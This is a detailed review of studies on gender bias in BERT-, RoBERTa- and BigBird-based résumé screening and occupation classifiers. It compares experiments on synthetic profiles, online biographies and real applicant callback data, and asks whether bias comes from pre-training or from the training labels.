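In their 2025 study, Peña and colleagues trained four scorers on 19,200 of the profiles. For both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, they trained one scorer on neutral scores and another on biased scores. They kept the encoders frozen and trained only the small head, over ten passes through the data. Each scorer then ranked the remaining 4,800 candidates, and the top 500 formed its shortlist. The researchers counted candidates as truly among the best if the neutral scores placed them in the top 500.

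| Encoder | Training scores | KL divergence | Men on shortlist | Women on shortlist | Selection-rate ratio | Men's recall | Women's recall | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Neutral | 0.008 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 0.946 | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| BERT | Biased | 0.310 | 69.4% | 30.6% | 0.441 | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa | Neutral | 0.012 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 0.916 | 74.0% | 77.2% | 75.2% |
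| RoBERTa | Biased | 0.339 | 67.0% | 33.0% | 0.493 | 83.6% | 56.0% | 69.8% |

With neutral scores, both scorers shortlisted slightly more women than men, so the ratios of 0.946 for BERT and 0.916 for RoBERTa are men's selection rate divided by women's. These differences are small enough to be chance. A random draw of 500 names would be at least as uneven as BERT's shortlist about half the time, and at least as uneven as RoBERTa's about a third of the time.

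When trained on the biased scores, both scorers gave men more than two-thirds of the places and fell far below the four-fifths threshold. Chance can't plausibly explain this, because the number of men in a random draw would typically differ from the expected 250 by about 11, and the BERT-based scorer shortlisted 347.

The comparison shows that the biased scores caused the gap. The two scorers in each pair had the same candidates, encoder and training settings, and differed only in their training scores. The associations that BERT and RoBERTa acquired in pre-training cannot explain the gap on their own, because the scorers trained on neutral scores used the same frozen encoders and did not favour men. Training on biased scores led the head to use gender information that the encoder already held from pre-training.

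Women's recall fell by 25 points for BERT and 21 for RoBERTa, while men's rose by about 10. Overall recall fell too, so an employer using the biased scorers would find fewer of the best candidates. (The printed overall recall of 75.2% for RoBERTa with neutral scores is probably a slip, since the figures for men and women imply 75.6%.)

### The people behind the percentages

The recall figures imply that the true top 500 contained 250 men and 250 women. This makes it possible to convert the percentages into numbers of people. For the two BERT-based scorers, they are:

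| | Men, neutral training | Women, neutral training | Men, biased training | Women, biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortlist | 243 | 257 | 347 | 153 |
| On the shortlist and in the true top 500 | 192 | 199 | 219 | 137 |
| On the shortlist but not in the true top 500 | 51 | 58 | 128 | 16 |
| In the true top 500 but left off | 58 | 51 | 31 | 113 |

The biased scorer's shortlist had 104 more men and 104 fewer women than the neutral scorer's. It included 27 more men from the best 500 candidates but 62 fewer women from that group, so the employer would have ended up with 35 fewer of the best candidates.

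The women on the biased shortlist were better qualified than the men. Of the 153 women, 137 (90%) belonged in the top 500, compared with 219 of the 347 men (63%). With neutral training, the figures were almost equal, at 77% for women and 79% for men. The biased training meant that women had to be better qualified than men to make the shortlist. The RoBERTa-based scorer shows the same pattern, with 140 of its 165 women belonging in the top 500, compared with 209 of its 335 men.

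A recruiter who looked only at the shortlist could easily miss the bias, because the women on it would seem impressive and nothing would show that the scorer had left out 113 others who deserved a place.

### What the head learned

The encoder was frozen, but training could still change the head's layers. Peña and colleagues examined the 300 numbers that the head's first layer produces for each candidate, using t-SNE, a method that plots long vectors as points on a flat map and tries to place similar ones close together. In the BERT-based scorer trained on neutral scores, candidates clustered by sector, which is the information needed for scoring. In the one trained on biased scores, the sectors were scattered or mixed, and most candidates fell into two regions, one for each gender.

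A map like this can suggest a pattern but doesn't measure it. In the 2023 study, Peña and colleagues measured it in a different scorer, which read the biographies with fastText word vectors and a small recurrent network and also received a photograph. They trained classifiers to predict gender from one of the scorer's internal layers. The best classifier was right 65% of the time when the scorer had been trained on neutral scores and 90% of the time when it had been trained on biased ones. Some information about gender therefore remains even when the scorer doesn't need it, and training on biased scores seems to make the scorer preserve much more.

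That older scorer also discriminated, which shows that a scorer can learn the bias without BERT or RoBERTa. When it was trained on neutral scores, its top 1,000 candidates included 519 men and 481 women. When it was trained on biased scores, they included 729 men and 271 women, a women-to-men ratio of 0.37. Longer lists normally give ratios closer to 1, so this gap was larger than the ones Peña and colleagues later found with BERT and RoBERTa. The photographs may have contributed, and so may training with absolute error, which can preserve more of a penalty than squared error does.

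### A check with other scorers

In 2026, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained new scorers on FairCVdb's biased scores, again with frozen encoders. They shortlisted only the top 100 of the 4,800 test candidates. The results below are for the original biographies, with names and pronouns left in:

| Encoder | Men on shortlist | Women on shortlist | Selection-rate ratio | Best men found | Best women found | KL divergence |
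|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79 | 21 | 0.266 | 45 of 49 | 20 of 51 | 0.217 |
| RoBERTa | 77 | 23 | 0.299 | 44 of 49 | 18 of 51 | 0.178 |

The gap appeared even though the researchers chose their models partly for fairness. They tried many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the layers, and judged each one by

error + *α* × KL divergence

The researchers repeated the search for several values of *α*, where a larger *α* gives more weight to treating men and women alike. They then picked the model with the lowest divergence among the best trade-offs with an acceptable error. The chosen models used an *α* of 0.2 for BERT and 0.3 for RoBERTa. But *α* affected only the choice of settings. Each scorer was still trained to match the biased scores, so this kind of selection could reduce the bias but had little chance of removing it.

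The ratios are lower than those of Peña and colleagues mainly because the list is shorter. One way to compare the studies is to assume that men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal spread and calculate how far apart the curves must be to produce each shortlist. Men's average score would be 0.46 standard deviations higher than women's with BERT and 0.40 with RoBERTa for Peña and colleagues, and 0.54 and 0.49 for Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys. Given how few women were in the top 100, the results are similar.

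The other seven encoders in the Brussels study produced the same pattern, with ratios between 0.235 and 0.333. For every encoder, the scorer found at least 44 of the 49 best men but fewer than half of the 51 best women. The gap therefore persists with a different head, different training settings and different encoders. However, the study included no scorers trained on neutral scores, so it can't show by itself that the biased scores caused the gap. The scorers' inputs are also not entirely clear, since the published version mentions 12 competencies and the preprint mentions seven.

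Petkova and colleagues' scorer gave a similar result, with women making up 23 of its top 100 candidates and only one of its top ten. The study comes from the same Brussels group and is a short summary of a bachelor's thesis, so it adds a little support but not independent confirmation.

Peña and colleagues report neither the average scores of men and women nor how many women the biased scores themselves would place in the top 500. Their results therefore don't show whether the scorers reproduced the penalty in part or in full, or amplified it. The error figures for Petkova and colleagues' scorer give a rough idea of how much of the penalty it learned. Its average error was 0.018, so the gap between its average scores for men and women can differ from the gap in the biased scores by at most twice that error, or 0.036. If the penalty was 0.1, the scorer reproduced at least 64% of it. It could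 also have amplified the penalty within this limit.

### Whether BERT or RoBERTa is more biased

These studies don't show that either encoder is less biased. In the Madrid study, BERT's lower selection-rate ratio suggests it was more biased, but RoBERTa's higher KL divergence suggests the opposite. In the Brussels study, BERT looked more biased on both measures, but the RoBERTa-based scorer found two fewer of the best women.

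The differences are also small. The shortlists differed by 12 women out of 500 in the first study and two out of 100 in the second. Both studies report a single trained scorer for each combination of encoder and training scores, and neither shows how much the results vary between random seeds. These figures give an employer no good reason to choose one encoder over the other.

### Fully fine-tuned scorers

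All the encoders in these experiments were frozen, but an employer with plenty of data would probably fine-tune the encoder. In theory, fine-tuning should not protect women from biased labels, because it gives the model more freedom to match them. The experimental evidence on fine-tuned encoders is much weaker than the evidence on frozen ones.

*Automated Resume Screening Using NLP*, a 2026 conference submission by Singhania, Akhtar and colleagues, does test versions of BERT and RoBERTa with all their weights fine-tuned. They generated 1,200 synthetic résumés for software engineers and labelled the top 40% as suitable for a shortlist. They trained both models on 80% of the résumés and tested them on the other 240. BERT was right 91.7% of the time and RoBERTa 93.2%.

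BERT's selection-rate ratio for gender was 0.71. The lowest ratio in the abstract, 0.68, is for race or ethnicity. The submission gives no gender ratio for RoBERTa, but it reports that both models showed more gender bias than simpler classifiers based on word counts.

The main problem is that the source of the gender gap is unknown. The labels came from a weighted sum of experience, matching skills, the rank of the candidate's university, the complexity of their projects, and certifications, none of which is gender. The submission says that the score "weighed all the protected attributes purposefully", but doesn't explain whether this gave women lower scores. If it didn't, the gap didn't come from biased labels and must have another cause, such as pre-training or chance. The study also didn't train a second model on different labels for comparison.

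Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Singhania and colleagues report a difference of 18 percentage points between the gender groups' selection rates and a ratio of 0.71. Together, these mean that the model shortlisted 62% of one group and 44% of the other, or roughly half of all applicants. But its precision and recall imply that it shortlisted about 40%. They also define the ratio as a comparison between groups, but elsewhere describe calculating it from résumés with the gender words swapped, which would be a different test.

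Even if the ratio of 0.71 is an ordinary comparison between groups, it is imprecise. If the test set had the same mix of genders as the full dataset, it would contain about 120 men and 96 women, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.93, so the bias could be large or fairly small.

This submission therefore provides little evidence on whether fully fine-tuned models reproduce bias from their labels. Repeating Peña and colleagues' four-scorer experiment with unfrozen encoders and several random seeds would be a better test. FairCVdb is public and already contains both sets of scores, so no new data would be needed.

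## Fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies: pre-training or training data?

The most thorough experiments on fully fine-tuned encoders train them to predict people's occupations from online biographies, not to score candidates. These experiments show what a model learns from data in which some occupations are mostly male and others mostly female, but they can't show whether it copies an employer's bias. Researchers have also used the task to study how much of a classifier's gender bias comes from RoBERTa's pre-training and how much from the fine-tuning data. An employer might deal with bias from pre-training by choosing another encoder, but would have to change the hiring data used for fine-tuning to deal with bias from that data.

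### Gaps despite correct labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bias in Bios in 2019 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that began with two capitalised words, followed by "is a" and an occupation. They kept the 28 most common occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies, half of them no longer than 72 tokens. They used the occupation in the first sentence as the label and gave the classifiers only the rest of the text.

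The study's three classifiers, all older than BERT, were one based on which words a biography contains, one based on averaged word vectors, and a small recurrent network. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained each of them on the original biographies and again after deleting first names and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". Scrubbing reduced the TPR gaps and left accuracy about the same, but large gaps remained in some occupations. The gaps also still followed each occupation's gender balance:

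| Classifier | Correlation between gap and share of women, original text | Same, scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Words present | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The scrubbed text still contained clues to gender. A network trained to predict gender from it was right 68% of the time, even with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The most useful words included "women", "husband" and "mother". The occupation network also gave more weight to "women" when it had no pronouns, which suggests that it used the word as a proxy for gender in their place.

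A classifier trained on correct labels can still treat women and men differently. Suppose a biography would suit a surgeon or a physician equally well, and the data contain as many surgeons as physicians. If women make up 15% of the surgeons and 50% of the physicians, a woman with this biography has a 23% chance of being a surgeon (0.15 out of 0.65), and a man has a 63% chance (0.85 out of 1.35). The most accurate classifier would therefore label the man a surgeon and the woman a physician. It would be right more often than a classifier that ignored gender, but it would mislabel every female surgeon with such a biography.

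Such gaps make an existing imbalance worse, as they did for female surgeons in the same study's test data. In a mostly female occupation, they work against men. If a classifier recognises 80% of 900 female nurses but only 68% of 100 male ones, men make up 10% of all the nurses but 8.6% of those it recognises.

Predicting someone's occupation is still different from deciding whether to hire them. In these studies, bias in the fine-tuning data mainly means that the proportion of women differs between occupations, not that the labels are unfair.

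### A pronoun test for pre-trained models

To find out whether bias comes from pre-training, researchers need to measure it before fine-tuning begins. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, devised a test based on BERT's original task of filling in hidden words. For the occupation "programmer", it works like this:

1. Hide the pronoun in "he is a programmer", and record the probabilities that BERT gives to "he" and "she" in the gap.
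2. Hide "programmer" as well, and record both probabilities again. These show how likely each pronoun is in such a sentence when the occupation is unknown.
3. Divide each probability from step 1 by the one for the same pronoun from step 2, and take the logarithm.
4. Subtract the result for "he" from the result for "she".

In symbols, with *p* for the probabilities from step 1 and *π* for those from step 2,

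pronoun score = log(*p*ₛₕₑ / *π*ₛₕₑ) − log(*p*ₕₑ / *π*ₕₑ)

A negative score means that naming the occupation makes "he" more likely relative to "she". Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 30% and "he" 40% when the occupation is hidden, then 20% and 60% when the word is "surgeon". The score is −0.81, meaning that "surgeon" cuts the odds of "she" against "he" to 44% of their earlier value.

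Kurita and colleagues applied the test to the titles of 1,000 highly paid jobs in a Maryland county, and BERT associated 88.5% of them more strongly with "he". They warned that this could affect résumé filters, but they didn't test one. BERT also associated 80% of positive character traits and 79% of negative ones with "he", so part of the 88.5% may reflect a general tilt towards "he" that step 2 fails to remove.

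Kurita and colleagues also found signs that pre-training affected a model trained on BERT's representations. The model predicted which of two people, if either, a pronoun referred to. Its training data contained 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns, and about 10% of each referred to neither person. But the model gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones. Since the training data were balanced, they attributed the difference to BERT. Full fine-tuning could give a different result, because it can overwrite what the encoder learned earlier.

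### RoBERTa with and without pre-training

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether stereotypes from pre-training carry over into a model's behaviour after fine-tuning, an idea they call the bias transfer hypothesis. They fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights on Bias in Bios, using biographies without pronouns. For each occupation they calculated the TPR ratio, the women's true positive rate divided by the men's. They then altered the encoder before fine-tuning and checked whether these ratios changed.

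Their most drastic change was to replace all the pre-trained weights with random ones, so that the model learned everything from the biographies. They also tried adding random noise to the table of word vectors, and a debiasing method that estimates a gender direction in the model's vectors and subtracts it. The table shows how closely the results for each altered model matched those for ordinary RoBERTa across the 28 occupations:

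| Change before fine-tuning | Correlation of pronoun scores with ordinary RoBERTa's | Correlation of gaps after fine-tuning with ordinary RoBERTa's |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Debiasing at 50 times the standard strength | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Removing pre-training eliminated the pattern of pronoun scores, as expected, but the gaps after fine-tuning were almost the same. If the gaps came mainly from pre-training, the changes that disturbed the pronoun scores most should also have disturbed the gaps most. Instead, uniform noise changed the gaps more than anything else did, while leaving the pronoun pattern largely intact.

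Debiasing reduced the pronoun scores but had little effect on the fine-tuned classifier. The classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one, however strongly Steed and colleagues applied the debiasing.

The correlation of 0.93 describes the pattern of gaps across occupations, not their size, since halving every gap would still give a correlation of 1. But Steed and colleagues also plot the gaps, and the plots show little change in size. Without pre-training, the model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, so an employer who discarded pre-training to avoid bias would lose accuracy and keep much the same gaps.

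They then looked for a better explanation of the gaps with a regression:

log(TPR ratio) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × pronoun score + *β*₂ × share of women + adjustments

The adjustments account for differences between sentence templates and model versions. Across all the pre-trained versions, a ten-percentage-point rise in an occupation's share of women was associated with a 6.5% rise in the TPR ratio. For example, if women's true positive rate is 80% of men's in one occupation, the regression predicts about 85% in an otherwise similar occupation where the share of women is ten points higher. For ordinary RoBERTa alone, the published coefficient implies a rise of about 5%.

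The pronoun score had little effect by comparison, and its direction was the opposite of what the transfer hypothesis predicts. Lowering the score by 0.3, about as much as debiasing lowered it for nurses, was associated with a 0.5% higher TPR ratio. Before the regression controlled for the share of women, occupations that RoBERTa associated with "she" tended to have higher TPR ratios, with a correlation of 0.43. This seems to be because the web pages used for pre-training and the biographies used for fine-tuning reflect the same society. Both associate nurses with women, for example, so the two measures are correlated even if neither affects the other.

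The regression is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests. For ordinary RoBERTa, the 140 observations are 28 occupations repeated across five templates, and each occupation's TPR ratio is the same in all five. The standard errors don't appear to account for this repetition, so they are probably too small. Mostly male occupations may also differ from mostly female ones in other ways that affect the gaps.

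The experiment without pre-training is more convincing because it changed the model directly. It shows that the gaps can arise without pre-training, though pre-training may still contribute to them. If web text and the biographies contain the same associations, either might be enough alone to produce the gaps. The model was also trained on hundreds of thousands of biographies. A model fine-tuned on an employer's 2,000 past applications would depend much more on its pre-training.

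### Two results from balancing the data

To test whether unequal shares of women cause the gaps, Steed and colleagues balanced the shares by discarding biographies of the more common gender in each occupation. The gaps hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between those before and after. Baksi, Singh and Joshi repeated the experiment with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) and found the same.

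Orgad and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with RoBERTa. They also balanced the data by discarding biographies, which they call subsampling, and compared this with oversampling, which repeats biographies of the gender that has fewer. Then they froze each fine-tuned encoder and trained a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data. The average gaps below are their published totals divided by 28.

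| Data for fine-tuning | Correlation between gap and share of women | Average gap (points) | Correlation after retraining the last layer | Average gap after retraining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 8.5 | 0.78 | 8.9 |
| Oversampled | 0.73 | 7.7 | 0.81 | 9.3 |
| Subsampled | 0.32 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 7.7 |

Subsampling cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 and the average gap by a third, with no loss of accuracy. But retraining only the last layer brought the correlation back to 0.70. A company that balanced its data for one model could therefore lose most of the benefit if it later reused the encoder and trained a new last layer on its old, unbalanced records.

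These results seem to contradict those of Steed and colleagues, but the two correlations measure different things. Steed and colleagues compared each occupation's gap before balancing with its gap afterwards. Orgad and colleagues compared the gaps with the share of women. An invented example with four occupations shows how one classifier can produce both results:

| Share of women | Gap before balancing (points) | Gap after balancing (points) |
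|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3 | +5 |
| 40% | −12 | −10 |
| 60% | −6 | −8 |
| 90% | +21 | +13 |

Balancing weakened the part of the gaps that followed the share of women, but left alone the part with other causes. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women fell from 0.70 to 0.31, while the correlation between the two columns of gaps is 0.90.

This doesn't explain the whole difference. If the gaps' correlation with the share of women falls from 0.76 to 0.32, the correlation between the old and new gaps can't mathematically exceed about 0.86. Steed and colleagues found 0.94, so their balancing probably had a smaller effect.

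The test data may account for some of this. Orgad and colleagues balanced their test set as well as their training data. This shouldn't change the true positive rates on average, because each is calculated within one gender, but it leaves fewer people in the most unbalanced occupations, so the gaps there are noisier. The noise weakens the correlation between the gaps and the share of women, especially once the real gaps have shrunk. In Steed and colleagues' comparison, noise can instead make the gaps before and after balancing look more alike, because the same few unusual biographies affect both if the test set contains the same people each time.

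The training text also differed, since Orgad and colleagues left the pronouns in when they balanced the data, while Steed and colleagues had removed them. A classifier can easily infer gender from pronouns and use it as a clue to occupation, and balancing makes that clue useless. Without pronouns, more of the gap may come from differences in what men and women write about, which balancing doesn't change. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but balancing scrubbed biographies and reporting both correlations would be a simple test.

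Steed and colleagues suggest that balancing may also have failed because pre-training makes a model resistant to simple changes in its data. Their evidence comes from a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, where classifiers often flag harmless comments that mention groups such as gay people. When the researchers removed all comments mentioning these groups from the fine-tuning data, pre-trained RoBERTa kept almost the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93 with the original. Without pre-training, the correlation fell to 0.09. Pre-training had evidently supplied associations that the fine-tuning data no longer contained.

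There are signs of this with biographies too. After Baksi and colleagues removed 75 words closely related to gender, BERT's gaps shrank in every occupation. In a version without pre-training, the gaps almost disappeared. One explanation is that pre-trained BERT can still use subtler clues that the other version doesn't pick up. The study shows these results only in plots, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

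### Whether the bias sits in the scoring head

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base to predict occupations from the biographies, and tracked compression, a measure of how easily a probe can extract gender from the encoder. Compression fell sharply in all three encoders, especially in the final layers. In many cases it ended up lower than in encoders fine-tuned the same way from random weights.

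They conclude that much of the bias in fine-tuned models "may originate from the classification head", the layer that predicts an occupation from the representation. If so, developers should focus more on the head than on the encoder. But this experiment didn't measure any gaps in the models' predictions, so the conclusion needs checking against other results.

Some of these support it. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their subsampled model, leaving the encoder unchanged, the average gap rose from 5.7 to 7.7 points. When they froze RoBERTa and trained only the head, subsampling cut the correlation between gaps and the share of women from 0.84 to 0.16.

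Other results show that the encoder matters too. Compression can fall a lot and still leave plenty of information about gender in the representation. The fine-tuned RoBERTa of Orgad and colleagues still had a compression of 4.12. In the simple case described earlier, with equal numbers of men and women, compression that high requires the representation to make gender at least 96% predictable, which is more than enough for a classification head to exploit.

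The encoders also produced different gaps when each was given a new last layer trained on the same data. The one fine-tuned on oversampled biographies had the highest compression, 8.52, and the largest average gap, 9.3 points. If the bias came only from the last layer, the choice of encoder should have made no difference. Across all the fine-tuned models, compression explained 5% of the variation in the total gap before retraining and 45% afterwards. The relationship was weaker for DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, where the figures were 0% and 20%.

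Steed and colleagues found further evidence that fine-tuning changes the encoder. When they repeated the pronoun test on the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the scores closely followed the share of women in each occupation in the biographies and had no clear relationship with the scores from before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had apparently replaced RoBERTa's earlier associations between occupations and gender with ones from the new data, which couldn't happen if only a head were trained on top of an unchanged encoder.

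The bias therefore depends on both the encoder, which determines how easily the head can use gender, and the head's training data, which determine whether using gender improves its predictions. These experiments did not test a head trained on balanced data on top of an encoder fine-tuned on unbalanced data. If that combination removed the gaps, a company could repair an existing model by retraining only the head.

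### Other evidence on whether bias transfers

Two years before the experiments on removing pre-training, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that changes to an encoder can affect later tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing bias, discarded the head, and fine-tuned the encoder on another dataset without further bias reduction. In several tests, the final model was less biased than one fine-tuned normally.

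But the benefit was often small, and it was weakest for gender. In one test, Jin and colleagues trained an encoder on Bias in Bios with debiasing, then fine-tuned it to match pronouns to people. Its performance differed by 9.3 points between sentences that followed gender stereotypes and sentences that went against them, compared with 10.5 points when the earlier training included no debiasing. The gap was smallest, at 8.0 points, for a model with no earlier training on biographies.

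More recent studies have moved from encoders to the generative models behind chatbots, which many people use without any fine-tuning. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral on sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They first compared the probabilities of possible continuations, then asked the model a multiple-choice question. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 for every model, so the bias carried over to the prompted answers.

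This doesn't contradict the findings on fine-tuned RoBERTa. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of biographies changes them. Sivakumar and colleagues also used the same measure before and after, which makes a high correlation more likely than in studies that compare pronoun scores with classification errors. Again, the correlation doesn't measure the size of the bias. In the largest Llama model, asking the question directly cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, although the pattern across occupations persisted. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause.

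Sivakumar and colleagues looked at one kind of fine-tuning, the general training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For Mistral and Falcon, the biases before and after this fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.98. This suggests that bias from pre-training can survive fine-tuning when the new data have little to do with the biased associations. Fine-tuning on an employer's hiring records is different because the records may teach the model to favour one gender.

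*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that later training can also change a model's gender bias in ways that counts of gendered words in the data don't predict. Gadhia and colleagues asked OLMo 3, whose training data is public, to write stories about people with given occupations and education. Each stage after pre-training made the model more likely to write about a woman. The data for the first of these stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which they consider too little to explain the change. An audit that only counts men and women in the fine-tuning data could miss such effects.

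Researchers still use Bias in Bios to test newer models, but the task has changed. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a small Qwen model chooses between a person's real profession and one fixed alternative, without a trained scoring head. Its gender gaps aren't comparable with those of a classifier choosing among 28 occupations.

*From Global to Local* (2025), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, cites a finding that bias from pre-training affects fine-tuned vision models only if the fine-tuning data are scarce or biased. Nobody has shown that the same holds for BERT or RoBERTa in recruitment. If it does, the biography experiments may understate how much pre-training matters for a company whose data are both scarce and biased, such as a few thousand past applications judged by prejudiced assessors.

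## Evidence from real applicants

Real applications include the text that people send to employers and the decisions recruiters made about them, which synthetic profiles and online biographies lack. Studies of real applicants can show how much a résumé reveals about gender and how many women a model selects. But real applications don't come with neutral scores, so these studies can't easily show that biased labels caused a gender gap.

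### How much a résumé reveals about gender

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, analysed 709,000 résumés sent to eight US IT firms. The firms' records included each applicant's self-reported gender and whether they received a callback. A revised version of the paper, *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, followed in 2022.

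Men and women often have different occupations, which makes gender easier to guess. To limit this effect, Parasurama and Sedoc paired men's and women's résumés that had the same level of degree, the same field of study and experience within two years of each other. The paired résumés also had to list similar skills, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their skill vectors. This left 348,000 résumés, half of them from women.

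They then trained several classifiers to predict gender. The simplest used weighted word counts. The main one was BigBird, a relative of BERT designed for long documents. BERT compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. BigBird makes only some of these comparisons, so its computation grows in proportion to the length. The training settings are typical of full fine-tuning, though the paper doesn't specify whether any layers were frozen.

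The study reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman's résumé a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Parasurama and Sedoc also calculated AUROC among applicants for the same job.

| Résumés | Removed from the text | Classifier | AUROC | AUROC within the same job |
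|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Nothing | Word counts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Matched | Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Matched | Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Matched | The same, plus gender words | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Matched | The same, plus hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Matched | The same, plus hobbies | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Matched | The same, plus hobbies | Averaged word vectors | 0.68 | 0.65 |

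BigBird could still tell men's and women's résumés apart fairly well after names, gender words and hobbies were removed, with an AUROC of 0.82. If its scores for each gender follow bell curves of equal spread, that means guessing correctly about 74% of the time, close to the 77% that a probe on BERT achieved with scrubbed synthetic profiles. By the formula for the average learned gap, a model trained with squared error on such text would retain about 31% of a constant penalty.

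The choice of classifier mattered more here than with the synthetic profiles, where averaged word vectors revealed almost as much as BERT. On real résumés, BigBird did much better than both simpler methods. Some of the clues are probably in how applicants combine words, which a word count can't capture.

The words that influenced BigBird most included "eagle", "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant" for men, and "ballet", "volunteered", "secretarial" and "collaboratively" for women. Another was "Wellesley", the name of a women's college like those that Amazon's program marked down. The lists also contain "his", "mom" and "actress", explicit gender words that the researchers had missed when scrubbing the data. But these words explain little of the result, because deleting the 100 most predictive features lowered the AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.81.

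The same word can indicate different genders in different kinds of text. In Emory Goizueta Business School's 2024 interview *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes*, Parasurama said that "married" and references to parenthood were more typical of men's résumés. Parasurama attributed this to women leaving such details out because employers tend to reward fathers and penalise mothers. In the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, by contrast, "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest predictors that the person was a woman. A list of gender proxies from one dataset may therefore work badly on another.

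### A screening model trained on callbacks

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained BigBird to predict which applicants received a callback. Its input was the résumé and basic facts about the job, such as the company, title, location and required skills. They wanted to know how much gender information they could delete before the model's predictions got worse.

To choose what to delete, they used SHAP, an attribution method that estimates how much a prediction changes when a word is hidden. They removed the most gender-predictive features from the test résumés in stages and ran the gender classifier on what remained:

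| Features removed | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|
| None beyond names, gender words and hobbies | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

The callback model's performance declined only after the AUROC for gender fell to about 0.70. Removing 40,000 features hid gender almost completely but made the callback model useless. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to guessing gender correctly about 64% of the time under the same bell-curve assumption, and about 12% of a constant penalty would remain.

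That figure is probably too optimistic, because Parasurama and Sedoc removed the words their gender classifier relied on most and then tested the same classifier again, without retraining it after each deletion. A new classifier trained on the shortened résumés could have learned to use other clues, as De-Arteaga and colleagues' occupation network did after scrubbing. An employer's scorer trained on the shortened résumés could do the same, so more of a penalty could remain than the 12% suggests.

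However, the loss in performance from deletion may be overstated. The researchers seem to have tested a single callback model on all the shortened résumés, and a model trained on shortened résumés might have performed better. If the recruiters' callbacks were biased, part of the loss also came from the model becoming less able to copy that bias.

Parasurama and Sedoc do not report how many men and women the callback model would have selected, or whether it missed good women more often than good men. They conclude that even a simple screening algorithm will pass on bias in its training data through proxies for gender. Their experiments show that the proxies exist, but they did not test whether the proxies led the model to disadvantage women.

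### Women with "masculine" résumés

Parasurama, Sedoc and Ghose (2022), in *Gendered Information in Resumes and Hiring Bias*, compared each applicant's gender with the gender that a model inferred from the anonymised résumé. According to the abstract on Parasurama's website, women whose résumés had masculine characteristics were less likely to receive a callback, after controlling for job-relevant characteristics. This suggests that some real callback data contain label bias, although recruiters may have responded to differences that the controls missed.

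Unlike the constant penalty in FairCVdb, this bias would depend on the combination of the applicant's gender and the résumé's style. Suppose recruiters take ten points off only women with masculine résumés, and women write 20% of such résumés. If the model can see names, it can learn to take about ten points off those women. Without names, it can't distinguish them from men with similar résumés, so it takes about two points off everyone with a masculine résumé. Deleting names would then remove most of the harm to these women but impose a small penalty on the men.

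In contrast, another abstract by Parasurama and Sedoc reports preliminary results in which removing names only minimally reduced a screening model's bias. If these results hold, the model must have learned some bias that didn't depend on names. The abstract gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the bias was.

### Predicting recruiters' and managers' decisions

Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, trained BigBird on a larger set of decisions, covering 799,000 applicants to eight US technology companies, 60% of them men. One model predicted whether an applicant passed the initial screening, with an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out applicants. Another predicted whether those who passed also got through the first interview stage, with an AUROC of 0.68.

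The researchers found no significant difference in predictive performance between men and women. This is weak evidence of fairness, since the decisions used for testing may be biased. If they calculated AUROC separately for each gender, it could not detect a uniform penalty, because taking ten points off every woman's score would not change how the women rank against each other.

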